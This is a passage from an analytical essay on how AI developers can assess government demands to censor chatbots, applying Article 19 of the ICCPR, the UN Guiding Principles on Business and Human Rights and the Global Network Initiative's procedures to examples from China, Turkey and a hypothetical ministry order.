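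Other American writers reject the premise. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who notes that the First Amendment has covered foreign propagandists and the dead because their speech benefits listeners. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the US Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. In Europe, Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* also uses the individual's right to receive information as a basis for protecting AI output. The analogies are imperfect because propagandists and dead authors intended to say something.

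Aswad's conclusion is more persuasive under the Covenant than a similar argument would be under the First Amendment, because Article 19 refers to information as well as ideas. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the article to include access to records that public bodies hold, whatever their source and form. Many such records are not anyone's speech in the sense that Atkinson and colleagues require. An automatic air pollution monitor has no intentions either, but a government that blocked the public from seeing its readings would be restricting information.

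Salib (2024) takes a less absolute position than Atkinson and colleagues. He argues that there is no protected speech without a communication from a protected speaker, but that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak. He worries that full protection would endanger laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes. This concern is weaker under Article 19, because its third paragraph lets a state restrict instructions for making a weapon if it can show that the restriction is necessary. Even on Salib's view, a person who uses a model to draft a political flyer has some protection against state interference with the model.

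No international court has settled whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) calls the question "still debated" and adds that the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on generative AI. The note proposes several considerations, including how much a person controlled the output and how closely it reflects what that person meant. Under these criteria, a flyer that a user plans, edits and hands out has a stronger claim to protection than text an automated system produces and posts by itself.

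The right to receive an answer also does not entitle a user to make a company supply one. Article 19 limits when a state can stop a willing developer from answering. The state may have to do more, because the Covenant obliges it to protect people from private interference with expression where the right can apply between private parties (see also ECNL, 2025). But a user cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about a company such as Google.

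### A ban on harming the national image

China's Interim Measures prohibit AI-generated content "harming the nation's image". A developer can assess this ban against the Covenant's test, but China has not ratified the Covenant, so failing the test would not establish a treaty violation.

The rule is public, which satisfies one part of legality, but it is far too vague to satisfy the rest. A death toll from a famine, a complaint about polluted air or a joke about a leader could all harm a country's image. The national standard, which the Chinese government might cite as detailed guidance, leaves companies to decide which speech does so. The Global Network Initiative warns that vague rules can lead companies to censor too aggressively because they fear punishment.

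The ban fails more clearly on its aim. Protecting a national image is not on the closed list of legitimate aims, and "the reputations of others" refers to people, not states. The government regards political stability as essential to public order and national security, but to justify the ban on either ground, it would have to show that a given kind of answer threatens one of them. Embarrassment to the government is not such a threat. The government also could not show that the ban is necessary, because it applies in advance to every user and every occasion, without a link to any particular danger.

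A service that gives an approved account of Chinese politics instead of refusing to answer may also affect the freedom to form an opinion. That freedom has no exceptions, so the three-part test does not apply. In a joint declaration listed by the OSCE, monitors warn that AI can favour government narratives, and they treat non-consensual manipulation of opinion as a violation of an absolute right. One slanted answer would hardly amount to coercion or manipulation, but a state would come much closer if it required all the chatbots available to its citizens to give the same slanted answers.

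Although this phrase fails, Article 4 of the Interim Measures also prohibits incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred. Those prohibitions serve aims that the Covenant recognises, so a developer has to assess each of them separately.

### An order to stop insults to a president

Turkey's July 2025 order against Grok's posts gets further. The authorities relied on a published criminal law, a court approved the order, and X could at least know which posts it had to block. The president is also a person, so the order can claim to protect the reputation of others. (The order covered insults to religious values too. The Committee considers laws against disrespect for a religion incompatible with the Covenant unless they address incitement to hatred.)

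Turkey's offence of insulting the president very probably fails the necessity test. Insulting a president is not enough on its own to justify a penalty, and the offence gives the president more protection than other citizens have. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Turkey, found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him over Facebook posts about Erdogan. The court indicated that Turkey should change the law.

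The case for the order has some merit, because some of Grok's answers were vulgar abuse that contributed little to public debate. A government would have a stronger case against a false statement of fact, such as an invented criminal conviction that a chatbot repeats to thousands of people. It could use an ordinary defamation law, with truth and public interest as defences, and seek a correction of that one claim.

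Broader orders are harder to justify. A court order to ensure that a model never insulted the president again would also fail the legality test, because the developer would have to predict which future jokes, summaries and translations an official might find insulting. Turkey's September order against Grok's entire X account was close to the generic ban that paragraph 43 rules out. The total ban that a minister had threatened in July would clearly be a generic ban.

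### A narrow order against incitement to violence

Suppose that, after two nights of attacks on an ethnic minority in one city, police discover people using a chatbot to write messages urging readers to burn named shops. Under a published law that defines incitement to violence, a court orders the developer to prevent the chatbot, for fourteen days, from writing calls to attack that minority. The court publishes its reasons and allows an appeal.

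This demand can pass all three steps. The law specifies what the developer must not produce, and the restriction protects the rights of others and public order. The police have evidence connecting the messages to attacks already under way. The time limit prevents the restriction from lasting much longer than the emergency. People can still use the chatbot to report the violence, criticise the police or organise a peaceful march.

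Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. But the UN Human Rights Committee says a state acting under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19, so a court must examine the evidence even when an order uses the word "incitement".

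That evidence can be harder to assess when a model is involved. The Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 text that The Future of Free Speech (2023) describes as a key global standard, sets out a six-part test for incitement that covers the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. A model has no intent, and an answer in a private chat initially reaches one person, so the court would need to consider what the user meant to do with the message and how many people were likely to see it.

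The same order would fail if the court extended it to every question about the minority, or renewed it automatically after the violence ended. A government could also label a call for peaceful protest as incitement. A developer therefore has to read the order and the reasons for it, not just its title.

### Can a company use a test written for states?

States drafted Article 19 to govern their own conduct. It is reasonable to doubt whether its test can guide a company, because a company cannot put its rules into law and has no national security of its own to protect.

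The debate began over social networks. In his 2018 report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/38/35), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies base their content rules on human rights law instead of their own preferences or the varying laws of states. In *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018), Aswad applied this approach to Twitter's rules against hateful conduct. She concluded that companies could and should align their rules with Article 19, but would need to discuss further with governments and civil society how some of its terms translate to companies.

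In *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020), Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that can lead to violence, objected to applying human rights law to companies as if they were governments. She argued that a government may restrict speech to protect national security, but a private company is in no position to judge what national security requires. She still thought human rights law could make companies' decisions more open to outside scrutiny, but said someone first has to work out, provision by provision, which parts suit a company and what they mean there.

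Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies content moderation, argued in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that human rights law often doesn't settle the hard cases platforms face, and that two companies can apply the same principles and reach opposite results. A company can then cite the law to make its decision appear more legitimate, even if it would have decided the same way anyway, and no court will correct it.

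Kaye and Aswad wrote before these criticisms, but their work partly answers them. Kaye thought human rights law would give companies a common public vocabulary for explaining their rules and firmer grounds than their own terms of service for resisting excessive state demands, though he did not claim that companies have the same obligations as governments. Aswad accepted that the work of adapting human rights law for companies was unfinished. Neither fully answers Douek, because a company using a shared vocabulary can still choose the interpretation that is least burdensome to it.

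How much this matters for an AI developer depends on what the developer is judging. When it judges a state demand, it applies the test to a government, as states intended, and doesn't have to imagine itself as one. It can read the law, look for its aim and ask the authorities what threat they have identified. It doesn't need secret intelligence to assess a national security claim, because the state bears the burden of proof and hasn't met it if officials offer no specific threat.

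Benesch's objection has little force here. Douek's still partly applies, because a developer that wants to keep its licence has a reason to find a demand proportionate, and its finding has no legal authority. But the worked examples suggest that the test gives fairly definite answers for the broadest political demands. Its answers are less certain for orders like the one about incitement, where they depend on local facts.

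When a developer instead writes its own rules on what a model may say about politicians or ethnic groups, it has to decide what should take the place of a law and which aims a company may pursue. It may have ordinary reasons, such as keeping a children's tutor away from party politics, that are not among the aims the Covenant lists. In *Rebuilding the Bulwark of Liberty*, The Future of Free Speech still favours applying human rights law to private moderation, partly because that law protects readers as well as speakers. The Council of Europe's note warns that a developer's own filters can become censorship if they are disproportionate.

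Developers have not applied the test well to their own policies. The Future of Free Speech examined AI companies' hate-speech policies and found that none precisely defined the protected groups and all used broad or open-ended clauses. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* similarly concludes that the major providers' policies fall short of human rights standards.

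A developer can also present a state's restriction as its own policy. Some models that the Oversight Board tested cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders. If a company adopted such a policy because an official had complained, it would be enforcing a state demand. The three-part test should still apply to that demand, but outsiders would need to know about the demand to apply the test.

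## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask when local law conflicts with human rights?

A developer can use the three-part test to judge a state demand, but Article 19 doesn't cover what a company should do when a demand fails the test. John Ruggie addressed this problem in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which contains 31 principles, each followed by a commentary.

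Suppose a developer offers a chatbot in a country that has joined the Covenant. The communications ministry orders the company to stop its model from criticising the head of state and threatens to revoke its licence. The ministry relies on a law against insulting the head of state, and the company concludes that this law fails the test.

Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing human rights and should address any harm to those rights in which it is involved. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. It also does not depend on how well the state meets its own obligations, so the developer cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the ministry breached the Covenant first. The developer also cannot make up for the censorship with good works elsewhere, such as free access for schools.

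The responsibility to respect human rights covers all internationally recognised rights and, under Principle 14, applies to every company. A small company can have simpler procedures, but a start-up whose model millions of people download can do severe harm and needs measures proportionate to that risk. The Principles are not binding, so Principle 11 by itself gives nobody a claim in court, and liability depends largely on national law.

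The developer in this example was willing to answer its users and would stop only because a ministry told it to. It would be carrying out the state's restriction on their expression, which is enough reason to apply Principle 11. This holds even though users have no right to make a company answer them, and a refusal by itself may not harm anyone's rights.

### Due diligence on a censorship order

Principle 15 lists what a company needs to meet this responsibility: a public policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to remedy harm. Due diligence, under Principle 17, means assessing harm to people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and communicating the results. It requires the developer to consider the student who wants a flyer and the reporter who wants a summary of a corruption case, as well as the lost licence that ordinary risk management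 would cover.

The process should start as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can increase or reduce the risks. Before entering the country, the developer could have read the insult law and tried to negotiate a licence that did not require it to change its model. It has fewer options once it has customers and employees there.

In the assessment under Principle 18, the developer should work out which people the order would affect, such as opposition organisers, speakers of a minority language who have few other writing tools, and users abroad who receive the same model. It should consult them directly if it can. If meeting the company would endanger a local activist, the developer can consult independent experts and human-rights defenders instead. It should repeat the assessment before major decisions, which for an AI company would include releasing a new model.

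Under Principle 19, the company has to give someone the authority and budget to act on the findings. In an AI company, that means involving the people who control post-training and the system prompt, because a human-rights officer who learns of the order after the training run can prevent very little. The Global Network Initiative accordingly advises companies to include their AI safety staff when they assess government demands. The Oversight Board wants due diligence at every stage, from the choice of training data to the conversation with the user. A developer that followed this advice would look for political refusals even where no government had asked for any.

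Principle 20 calls on companies to track how well they are addressing human-rights harms, using suitable indicators and feedback from the people affected. The developer could test each new version of the model with the same requests about this leader and several others, in the local language, and record which requests it refuses and which answers have become more flattering.

Under Principle 21, the company should publish enough information for outsiders to judge its response, and it should report formally if it operates where severe harm is likely. But its disclosures must not endanger users or employees. A developer with staff in the country may therefore have good reason to omit some details or delay publication.

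### Causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. A company causes a harm if its own conduct produces the harm, and contributes if its conduct helps someone else produce it. A company that has done neither can still be "directly linked" to a harm through a business relationship, for example when a customer uses its product to violate someone's rights. Ruggie defined business relationships broadly enough to include state bodies. He also counted omissions as conduct, so a developer that never checks whether censored training data has made its model refuse requests could be responsible for the result.

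If the developer obeys the ministry by training its model to refuse, it is at least contributing to the harm. One could argue that it causes the harm, because the refusal comes from a model it altered, or that it and the ministry cause the harm together. The label makes little practical difference, because in either case the developer should stop or prevent its own part and help remedy the damage. If it is a contributor, it should also use whatever influence it has over the ministry to reduce any remaining harm.

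Suppose the developer has received no order, but a telephone company in the country rents access to its model and adds a filter that blocks criticism of the head of state. The telephone company is restricting its customers, and a developer that supplied a general-purpose model is probably only linked to the harm. It should try to persuade or require the telephone company to stop. The developer would be contributing to the harm if it built a special version for the telephone company or advertised the model to governments as easy to censor. The UN B-Tech Project's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* supports this distinction. B-Tech, the UN human rights office's programme on technology companies, considers that a company can contribute to harm a third party does with its product, and that the company's activities include design, promotion, selling and licensing.

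The Oversight Board also concludes from Principle 19 that developers should address the harm that restrictions in their models cause through customers' products, and help those customers understand when government pressure has affected a model's answers. A bank that rents a model, for example, cannot discover this by itself.

Open weights are the hardest case. A state-owned firm could download a model, train it to praise the head of state and offer it to the public without the developer ever hearing of the firm. Ruggie's definition of a business relationship includes any entity directly linked to a company's products, which could cover the firm, though the word "relationship" suggests that the two have had some dealings. Even if a link exists, the developer can't recall the weights. It can enforce its licence if a court will help, object in public, and keep the original model available so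 that people can compare the two versions.

Calling this developer a contributor would be harsh, because its original model contained no such restriction and the firm could have used another open model. The conclusion changes if the developer trained the refusal into the weights before publishing them, because every copy then contains the developer's restriction, whoever runs it.

### What Principle 23 requires

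The points above do not settle whether the developer should obey the ministry. Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles has three clauses on conflicts between local law and human rights.

Under the first, companies should "comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights ...". The developer in the example can't fully do both, but it should first check that the conflict is real. An official's telephone call is not a law, and the ministry may lack the power to order changes to a model. The insult law may cover only published statements, not private drafts. The company can also ask whether the law applies to users in other countries. A developer that obeys without asking these questions may restrict far more speech than the law requires.

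Under the second clause, a company facing a real conflict should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". The commentary adds that if local conditions make it impossible to meet the responsibility fully, the company should respect those principles "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to demonstrate its efforts. A company can fulfil this duty to try even if the censorship continues, but the developer should choose the response that does the least damage to users' rights and keep a record of what it considered. For example, if the law forbids insults to the head of state, a model that refuses every question about the government's record restricts far more speech than the law requires.

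Ruggie did not list the possible responses, but the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) names several in its work on conflicting laws: complying in an alternative way, challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country. The developer might, for instance, ask for a written order, appeal it, and leave the model unchanged until a court decides.

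Under the third clause, companies should treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human-rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance. In practice, they should handle that risk as they would bribery, without weighing it against expected revenue. The commentary cites abuses by security forces in conflict zones as an example, and notes that companies can face civil claims abroad and that directors can be personally liable. Under the prevailing standard in international criminal law, a person aids a crime by knowingly giving practical help that substantially affects it.

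The Principles do not define "gross abuse". A refusal to write a flyer would not ordinarily be one. But if the ministry also demanded the names of everyone who had asked for a flyer, and the developer knew that the police tortured such people, handing over the names could make the company complicit in torture. The third clause would then fully apply.

For ordinary censorship, Principle 23 does not state whether a company may break a valid local law that violates human rights. A developer can cite the duty to respect rights if it refuses a censorship order, or the duty to obey the law if it complies. The principle also does not explain when respecting rights becomes "impossible". Taken literally, respecting rights is never impossible, because a company can always stop operating in the country. That reading would make the second clause almost redundant, so the word must mean something less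 absolute. The threat of prison for local employees is surely enough. It is much less clear whether losing a profitable market is enough, and no tribunal exists to settle the question.

Still, the Principle rules out the common position that a company has done its duty once it has obeyed local law. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all instruct their users not to violate local laws. A developer may have good reasons for this rule, including preventing fraud and protecting children. But if it trained its model to enforce the rule without exceptions, it would follow the requirement in Principle 23's opening clause to comply with the law and ignore the requirement to respect human rights. The model would then refuse the flyer even if no official had asked it to.

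### Severity and leverage

A company often cannot deal with every harm at once. Principle 24 allows it to start with the most severe, and with those that delay would make impossible to repair. Under the commentary on Principle 14, severity depends on a harm's scale, scope and "irremediable character". The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is the panel of independent experts that promotes the Principles. Its 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment*, explains scale as the gravity of the harm and scope as the number of people it affects or could affect.

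If a model refuses to write a flyer, the harm to a fluent writer is small. The harm is graver if the model refuses to tell someone where the police have closed roads during a protest. The scope can be very large, since one change to a popular model affects everyone who uses it. Some effects also can't be undone. The developer can remove a filter in a day, but information that a voter lacked before an election then arrives too late for the vote, and the developer cannot recall published weights.

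These measures can conflict. Suppose the ministry demands both a political filter and the identities of users who criticise the head of state. The filter affects more people, but disclosure can send someone to prison, so the developer should protect the identities first. It should then address restrictions that would take effect just before an election, ahead of less urgent ones such as a refusal to write satirical poems.

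What the developer can achieve depends on its leverage, which Ruggie defined as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes a harm. The developer has considerable leverage over the telephone company in the earlier example, because it can write conditions into the contract and suspend access to the model. It usually has much less over a ministry. Principle 19's commentary suggests that companies can increase their leverage by working with others, and there is some evidence that this can succeed. India's government, for example, dropped the permission requirement in its advisory after the industry criticised it. But India has an independent press and courts, and the same approach would be less promising in a country where companies can't openly criticise a regulator.

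The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights points out that a single customer may be unable to make an AI developer change its practices, but that a group might. For example, several newspapers that rent the same model could together ask the developer to test it for refusals to answer political questions and publish the results.

If a company lacks leverage and cannot get more, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing what harm that would do to people's rights. A later section discusses leaving a whole country. The commentary recognises that some relationships are "crucial", such as those that provide an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. A supplier of specialised chips might qualify. A large market is harder to fit into that description, even though losing it would cost the company money. A company that stays while the abuse continues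 should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should be prepared to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

### Remedy for someone refused an answer

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company that is only linked to the harm need not, though it may choose to help. The remedies listed under Principle 25 include apologies, restitution, compensation, punishment and guarantees that the harm will not recur.

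Most of these remedies are hard to apply to a refused answer. Money would seldom be appropriate, because few people could say what a flyer was worth. The closest thing to restitution is providing the answer while it is still useful, so a complaint about a refusal in the week of a protest needs a decision within days. If the law prevents the company from answering, the company can at least tell the user that a state restriction was the reason for the refusal, unless the law forbids that too. Changing the model is probably the most valuable remedy, because it also helps people who never complained.

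People have to know that something happened before they can complain. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights holds that remedy depends on transparency and on notifying users before and after a company deploys an AI system. It adds that victims struggle to document and quantify the harm, and recommends that states shift the burden of proof to companies and public authorities. Shifting the burden would help a user whose request for a flyer was refused, since that user has no access to the training records and cannot trust the model's explanation of the refusal. It would do less for a user who received a flattering biography of the head of state and saw nothing wrong with it.

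Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a grievance mechanism, a procedure through which people can complain directly to the company without having to show that their complaint amounts to a human-rights abuse. Under Principle 31, the procedure should be known to the people it is for, follow a clear timetable and produce outcomes compatible with human rights. The commentary lists fear of reprisal among the barriers to using such a procedure. This matters a great deal in the example, because a file of complaints about refused political requests is also a list of people who wanted to criticise the head of state. The developer should accept anonymous complaints and keep as little data about them as it can.

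A complaints procedure cannot cancel the ministry's order. Under Principle 25, states should provide courts and other remedies, but here the state imposed the restriction, and its courts may not be independent. The user could instead turn to a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office in the developer's home country might examine the developer's conduct, but the user would still have to find out about the office and establish what the developer did.

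### What UN bodies have said about generative AI

Ruggie finished the Guiding Principles more than a decade before chatbots became popular, and UN bodies have only recently begun to apply the principles to chatbots. In its May 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warned that AI can stifle dissent and limit access to diverse viewpoints. The report mainly concerns "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and organisations that buy AI from others. Its guidance therefore applies more directly to a bank or ministry that uses a chatbot than to the company that trains one, although the Working Group noted that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

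The UN human rights office covered developers in a separate report to the same session of the Human Rights Council. The report explores how companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the Guiding Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. That November, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the UN's business and human rights forum that using generative AI for purely political or economic gain can "manipulate, distort, and distract". He said the rights under threat include free expression and political participation, according to AFP's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025).

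Türk's office addressed the role of governments in a report of 18 June 2026. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the report treats human rights due diligence as an obligation of states as well as a tool for companies. On this view, the ministry in the example should itself have examined how its order would affect users' rights.

B-Tech has produced more practical material, including a taxonomy of the human-rights risks of generative AI. In an interview published as UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, a member of the UN human rights office said that an AI tool's effects depend partly on how strong the rule of law is where people use it. A developer could apply this by treating a request for a political filter as riskier in a country without independent courts.

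In July 2026, the UN human rights office and several partners held a discussion in Geneva on B-Tech's toolkit for bringing human rights into AI development. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that B-Tech was also working on a guide to due diligence for individual products. The OECD's representative argued that companies already have the framework they need and that the difficulty is in implementing and enforcing it consistently. Participants from Japan added that voluntary rules take effect only through developers' everyday choices about data, testing and safeguards. Both remarks apply to political refusals, because Ruggie's steps are clear enough for a developer to follow, but nobody can force it to.

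### Whose law and whose values?

Suppose the developer follows all of Ruggie's recommendations and decides to resist the order. A local critic could object that nobody in the country elected the company. Its managers live abroad and its engineers may not speak the language, yet they have decided that a national law doesn't deserve obedience. If many citizens revere their monarch, they may see a machine that mocks him on request as a foreign imposition. The complaint is more serious because a few American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so citizens who dislike those companies' values have few alternatives.

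Governments have expressed a version of this view. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Thailand and Vietnam, adopted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration in 2012. It describes human rights as universal but says states should consider regional and national context, including differences in politics, culture and religion, when they put those rights into practice.

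In a draft chapter on the Guiding Principles, Backer (2026) makes a philosophical argument based on the Universal Declaration's clause about morality, public order and the general welfare, and on everyone's duties to the community. Backer concludes that individual rights derive from these requirements and are subordinate to the political community in which a person lives. If so, a foreign company that appeals to individual rights against the community's law misunderstands where those rights come from.

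The Declaration does not go that far. It names these requirements as grounds for limiting rights, which assumes that people already have those rights. It also refers to the needs of a democratic society, and a law that punishes people for criticising their ruler is hard to defend as one of those needs.

The stronger reply is that dissenters belong to the community too. Arnon Nampa, the imprisoned Thai lawyer, did not get the idea of criticising the monarchy from a foreign company. Hundreds of convictions under Thailand's law show that people inside the country disagree about it. A government that imprisons people for speaking can't treat silence as consent. Citizens who revere the king remain free to praise him and don't have to ask a chatbot for a hostile flyer. At the Geneva discussion, Pria Chetty, who heads Research ICT Africa, said of transparency and security requirements that "the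 Universal Declaration does not scale down at borders". Her organisation works from South Africa, so support for universal standards does not come only from the countries where most developers are based.

Thailand and Vietnam are also bound by the Covenant, and a later, non-binding regional declaration does not release them from it. This reply is weaker against Saudi Arabia or China, where the developer has to rely on the argument about dissenters and on the endorsement of the Guiding Principles by the Human Rights Council, a body of states.

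Sovereignty is a poor argument for restricting users in every country. If the developer trains the refusal into a model it offers worldwide, it applies the country's insult law to Australians and Brazilians, whose legislatures never adopted it. A government that objects to foreign values in the chatbots its citizens use has no good reason to want its own values built into chatbots used elsewhere.

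These replies do not fully answer the objection. According to Research ICT Africa, the Geneva panellists complained that most AI products reaching Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere and are built with little regard for local rules, data and labour markets. Chetty warned that a product can comply fully where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it. A developer abroad may mistake a slur for a joke, or fail to see that a phrase is a call to attack a minority. Under Principle 18, the company should consult the people its decision will affect, which addresses part of this problem. Those people may well disagree, and the company must then decide without a mandate from them. It can reasonably defer to local opinion on forms of address, tone and religious courtesy, where a concession does users little harm. It has much less reason to defer when officials want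 its model to stop helping citizens criticise them.

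## What does the Global Network Initiative add, and which AI developers have joined?

Principle 23 leaves a developer to work out how to honour human rights when a ministry demands censorship, and nobody checks the result. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives its member companies a procedure for handling such demands, and outside assessors examine how the companies follow it.

Two episodes in China led to the founding of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). In 2004, the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the Communist Party's instructions to the press about the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2006, Google opened a Chinese search engine that left out results the government had banned. After hostile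 hearings in the US Congress, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo negotiated with human-rights groups, investors and academics, and together they launched GNI in October 2008. *The Global Network Initiative Balances Freedoms and Business Needs* (Seltzer, 2008) describes it as a group of companies that had agreed to a code of conduct.

The central commitment in *The GNI Principles* of the Global Network Initiative closely resembles Principle 23, but a second document adds practical detail.

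### From a ministry's call to the company's answer

Under guideline 3.1 of the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a company needs a policy for government demands that arrive without a written order, such as a phone call from a communications ministry official asking a developer to stop its chatbot from criticising the head of state. The policy also needs to cover demands that a government makes through third parties to evade its own legal procedures, and how the company decides when to challenge a demand.

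A company that receives a demand by telephone should ask for it in writing. The document should explain the legal basis, identify the government body, and carry the name, title and signature of an authorised official. The company can accept a spoken demand in an emergency or where the law permits one, but it has to keep its own record. Asking for a signature may end some demands, because an official who is willing to telephone may not want to sign an order that a newspaper could later print.

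The company then assesses the order against domestic law and international standards, including Article 19. An order is overbroad if, for example, it restricts more information than one would expect from its stated purpose. A ban on "insults" that also covered questions about the state budget would be overbroad. A sufficiently senior manager has to approve the response, so the decision shouldn't rest with a local sales manager who needs the licence.

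If the company has to comply, it should interpret the order and the ministry's jurisdiction narrowly, for example by applying the order only to users in that country.

Under Guideline 3.3, a company that receives an order that appears overbroad or unlawful can ask officials to clarify or change it, seek help from other authorities, international bodies or civil society groups, and challenge the government in its own courts. Global Network Initiative members do not have to sue every time. They may choose cases by the likely benefit to users' rights, the chance of success, the severity of the restriction, the cost, and whether the case is typical or part of a trend. These criteria are sensible for a company that receives thousands of demands, but a company could also use them to justify never suing.

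Under guideline 3.5, the company should publish the laws that require it to restrict content and its policy for responding to governments. When it blocks something, it should tell users clearly and promptly, giving the reason and the authority responsible. It should also keep a record of the demands it receives.

A separate guideline covers voluntary agreements, meaning those no law requires. Members commit not to enter any that limit users' expression in ways inconsistent with the Principles, and to end any existing ones within three years of joining. This could rule out a developer quietly agreeing with a ministry to restrict political speech in return for a public contract.

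The company must still decide what to do if the officials insist and no court will help. At GNI's annual forum in November 2024, Alex Walden of Google said the company balances the GNI principles against the state mandates it must obey to keep operating, and considers offering its services part of its commitment to free expression (Prabu and Ross, 2024, *GNI ALF 2024 on Global Dynamics in Govt Demands of Tech*). This argument has some merit, since a citizen may learn more with a lightly filtered chatbot than without one. But it can justify almost any single concession, because even a heavily filtered service may be better than none.

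### Applying the procedure to a model

GNI designed the procedure for companies that carry, store or help people find what others have written. In the annex to its October 2025 brief, the Global Network Initiative extended it to AI services:

| Step | Who should act | What the annex recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | All companies in the AI value chain | Continuing human rights due diligence, and a policy on government interventions, published where possible |
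| Get the demand in writing | All | Documentation by both the government and the company |
| Assess it | All | A judgment of its legality, legitimacy and necessity |
| Read it narrowly | All | A narrow interpretation of the intervention |
| Contest it | All | Advocacy against disproportionate interventions, or a challenge to them |
| Tell users | Deployers | Disclosure of the relevant laws and company policies, and notice in individual cases where the law permits |
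| Keep records | All | A record of interventions related to AI services |

The procedure also works well for an AI developer if it meets the demand with a filter. The developer can read the order, block what the order covers for users in one country, and tell those users about it.

It is much less clear how a developer can keep to a narrow reading of an order if it complies through post-training. The restriction then applies wherever the weights are used, so a developer could interpret the order carefully and still apply it far too widely. The annex mentions training only in connection with the risks of collecting and storing data, and it does not mention weights.

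Elsewhere in the brief, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) warns governments that placing conditions on a model's inputs to restrict its outputs is likely to have disproportionate and unintended effects. It also cites the difficulty of retraining models as a reason to avoid harms that are hard to remedy later. Developers would benefit from the same warning, but GNI did not use it to advise companies on where to put a restriction.

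The annex makes deployers responsible for telling users about restrictions. Google deploys its own chatbot, so it would have to inform Gemini's users. But the annex does not expressly require a developer that only rents a model to a bank to tell the bank about a restriction, let alone the bank's customers. Members should use "best efforts" to make business partners follow the Principles, and the annex recommends publishing due diligence where possible. A conscientious developer could therefore disclose the restriction anyway, but one that preferred not to could argue that the annex does not expressly require it.

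The procedure also assumes that a government makes an identifiable demand. Under China's national standard, a company restricts its model before launch, so it has no specific demand to assess or challenge. GNI's guidelines on human rights impact assessments are more useful here. GNI recommends these assessments before a company enters a market or introduces a product where free expression is at risk. If a model has absorbed censorship from its training data, there may have been no demand at all, as could be the case with Gemini's refusal to make the Thai flyer.

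Some members foresaw these difficulties at the 2024 forum, Prabu and Ross report. Alex Warofka of Meta predicted that governments would demand that models stop criticising them. He said companies would need to think more about how to resist, because it is less clear who is responsible for a model's output than for social media posts, which users plainly wrote. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, pointed out that governments can also influence the tests developers use to decide whether a model is "safe". These tests are opaque, so outsiders struggle to spot and resist political influence.

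GNI's executive director, Jason Pielemeier, told the forum that AI continued old problems rather than changing their nature. He is probably right about governments' motives, though less clearly so about remedies, since a company can restore a deleted post but can't recall published model weights.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) also trains companies to handle government demands, although the training has mostly concerned older services. GNI and the Trust and Safety Foundation developed a workshop exercise on overbroad demands to social media, messaging and open web companies. A companion exercise, GNI's *Rights-Respecting Responses to Government Demands for Censorship via Automated Platforms*, describes an authority that can order the blocking of pirated material but has no legal basis for connecting a government system directly to companies' takedown tools. An AI developer could face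 a similar problem if a regulator wanted to update a chatbot's filter directly. More recently, GNI held a learning call on government demands of AI, listed in its *News & Media Releases* for November 2026.

### Who checks the members?

Outside organisations accredited by the Global Network Initiative's board assess each company every two to three years, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. These assessors must disclose anything that might compromise their independence, and for twelve months afterwards they may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it.

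The assessor reviews the company's policies and systems, then examines how they worked in specific cases. The company can correct factual errors in the draft report and suggest revisions and redactions. GNI's Accountability Committee makes an initial finding, and the board decides whether the company is "making good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time."

A company can pass the Global Network Initiative's assessment despite handling some demands badly, as long as its procedures are sound and improving. The Initiative says it can't check every response by companies that have billions of users and receive thousands of government requests a year, and that it also wants the assessments to help companies learn. Both reasons are reasonable, but they mean that a pass doesn't show that a company responded properly to any particular government.

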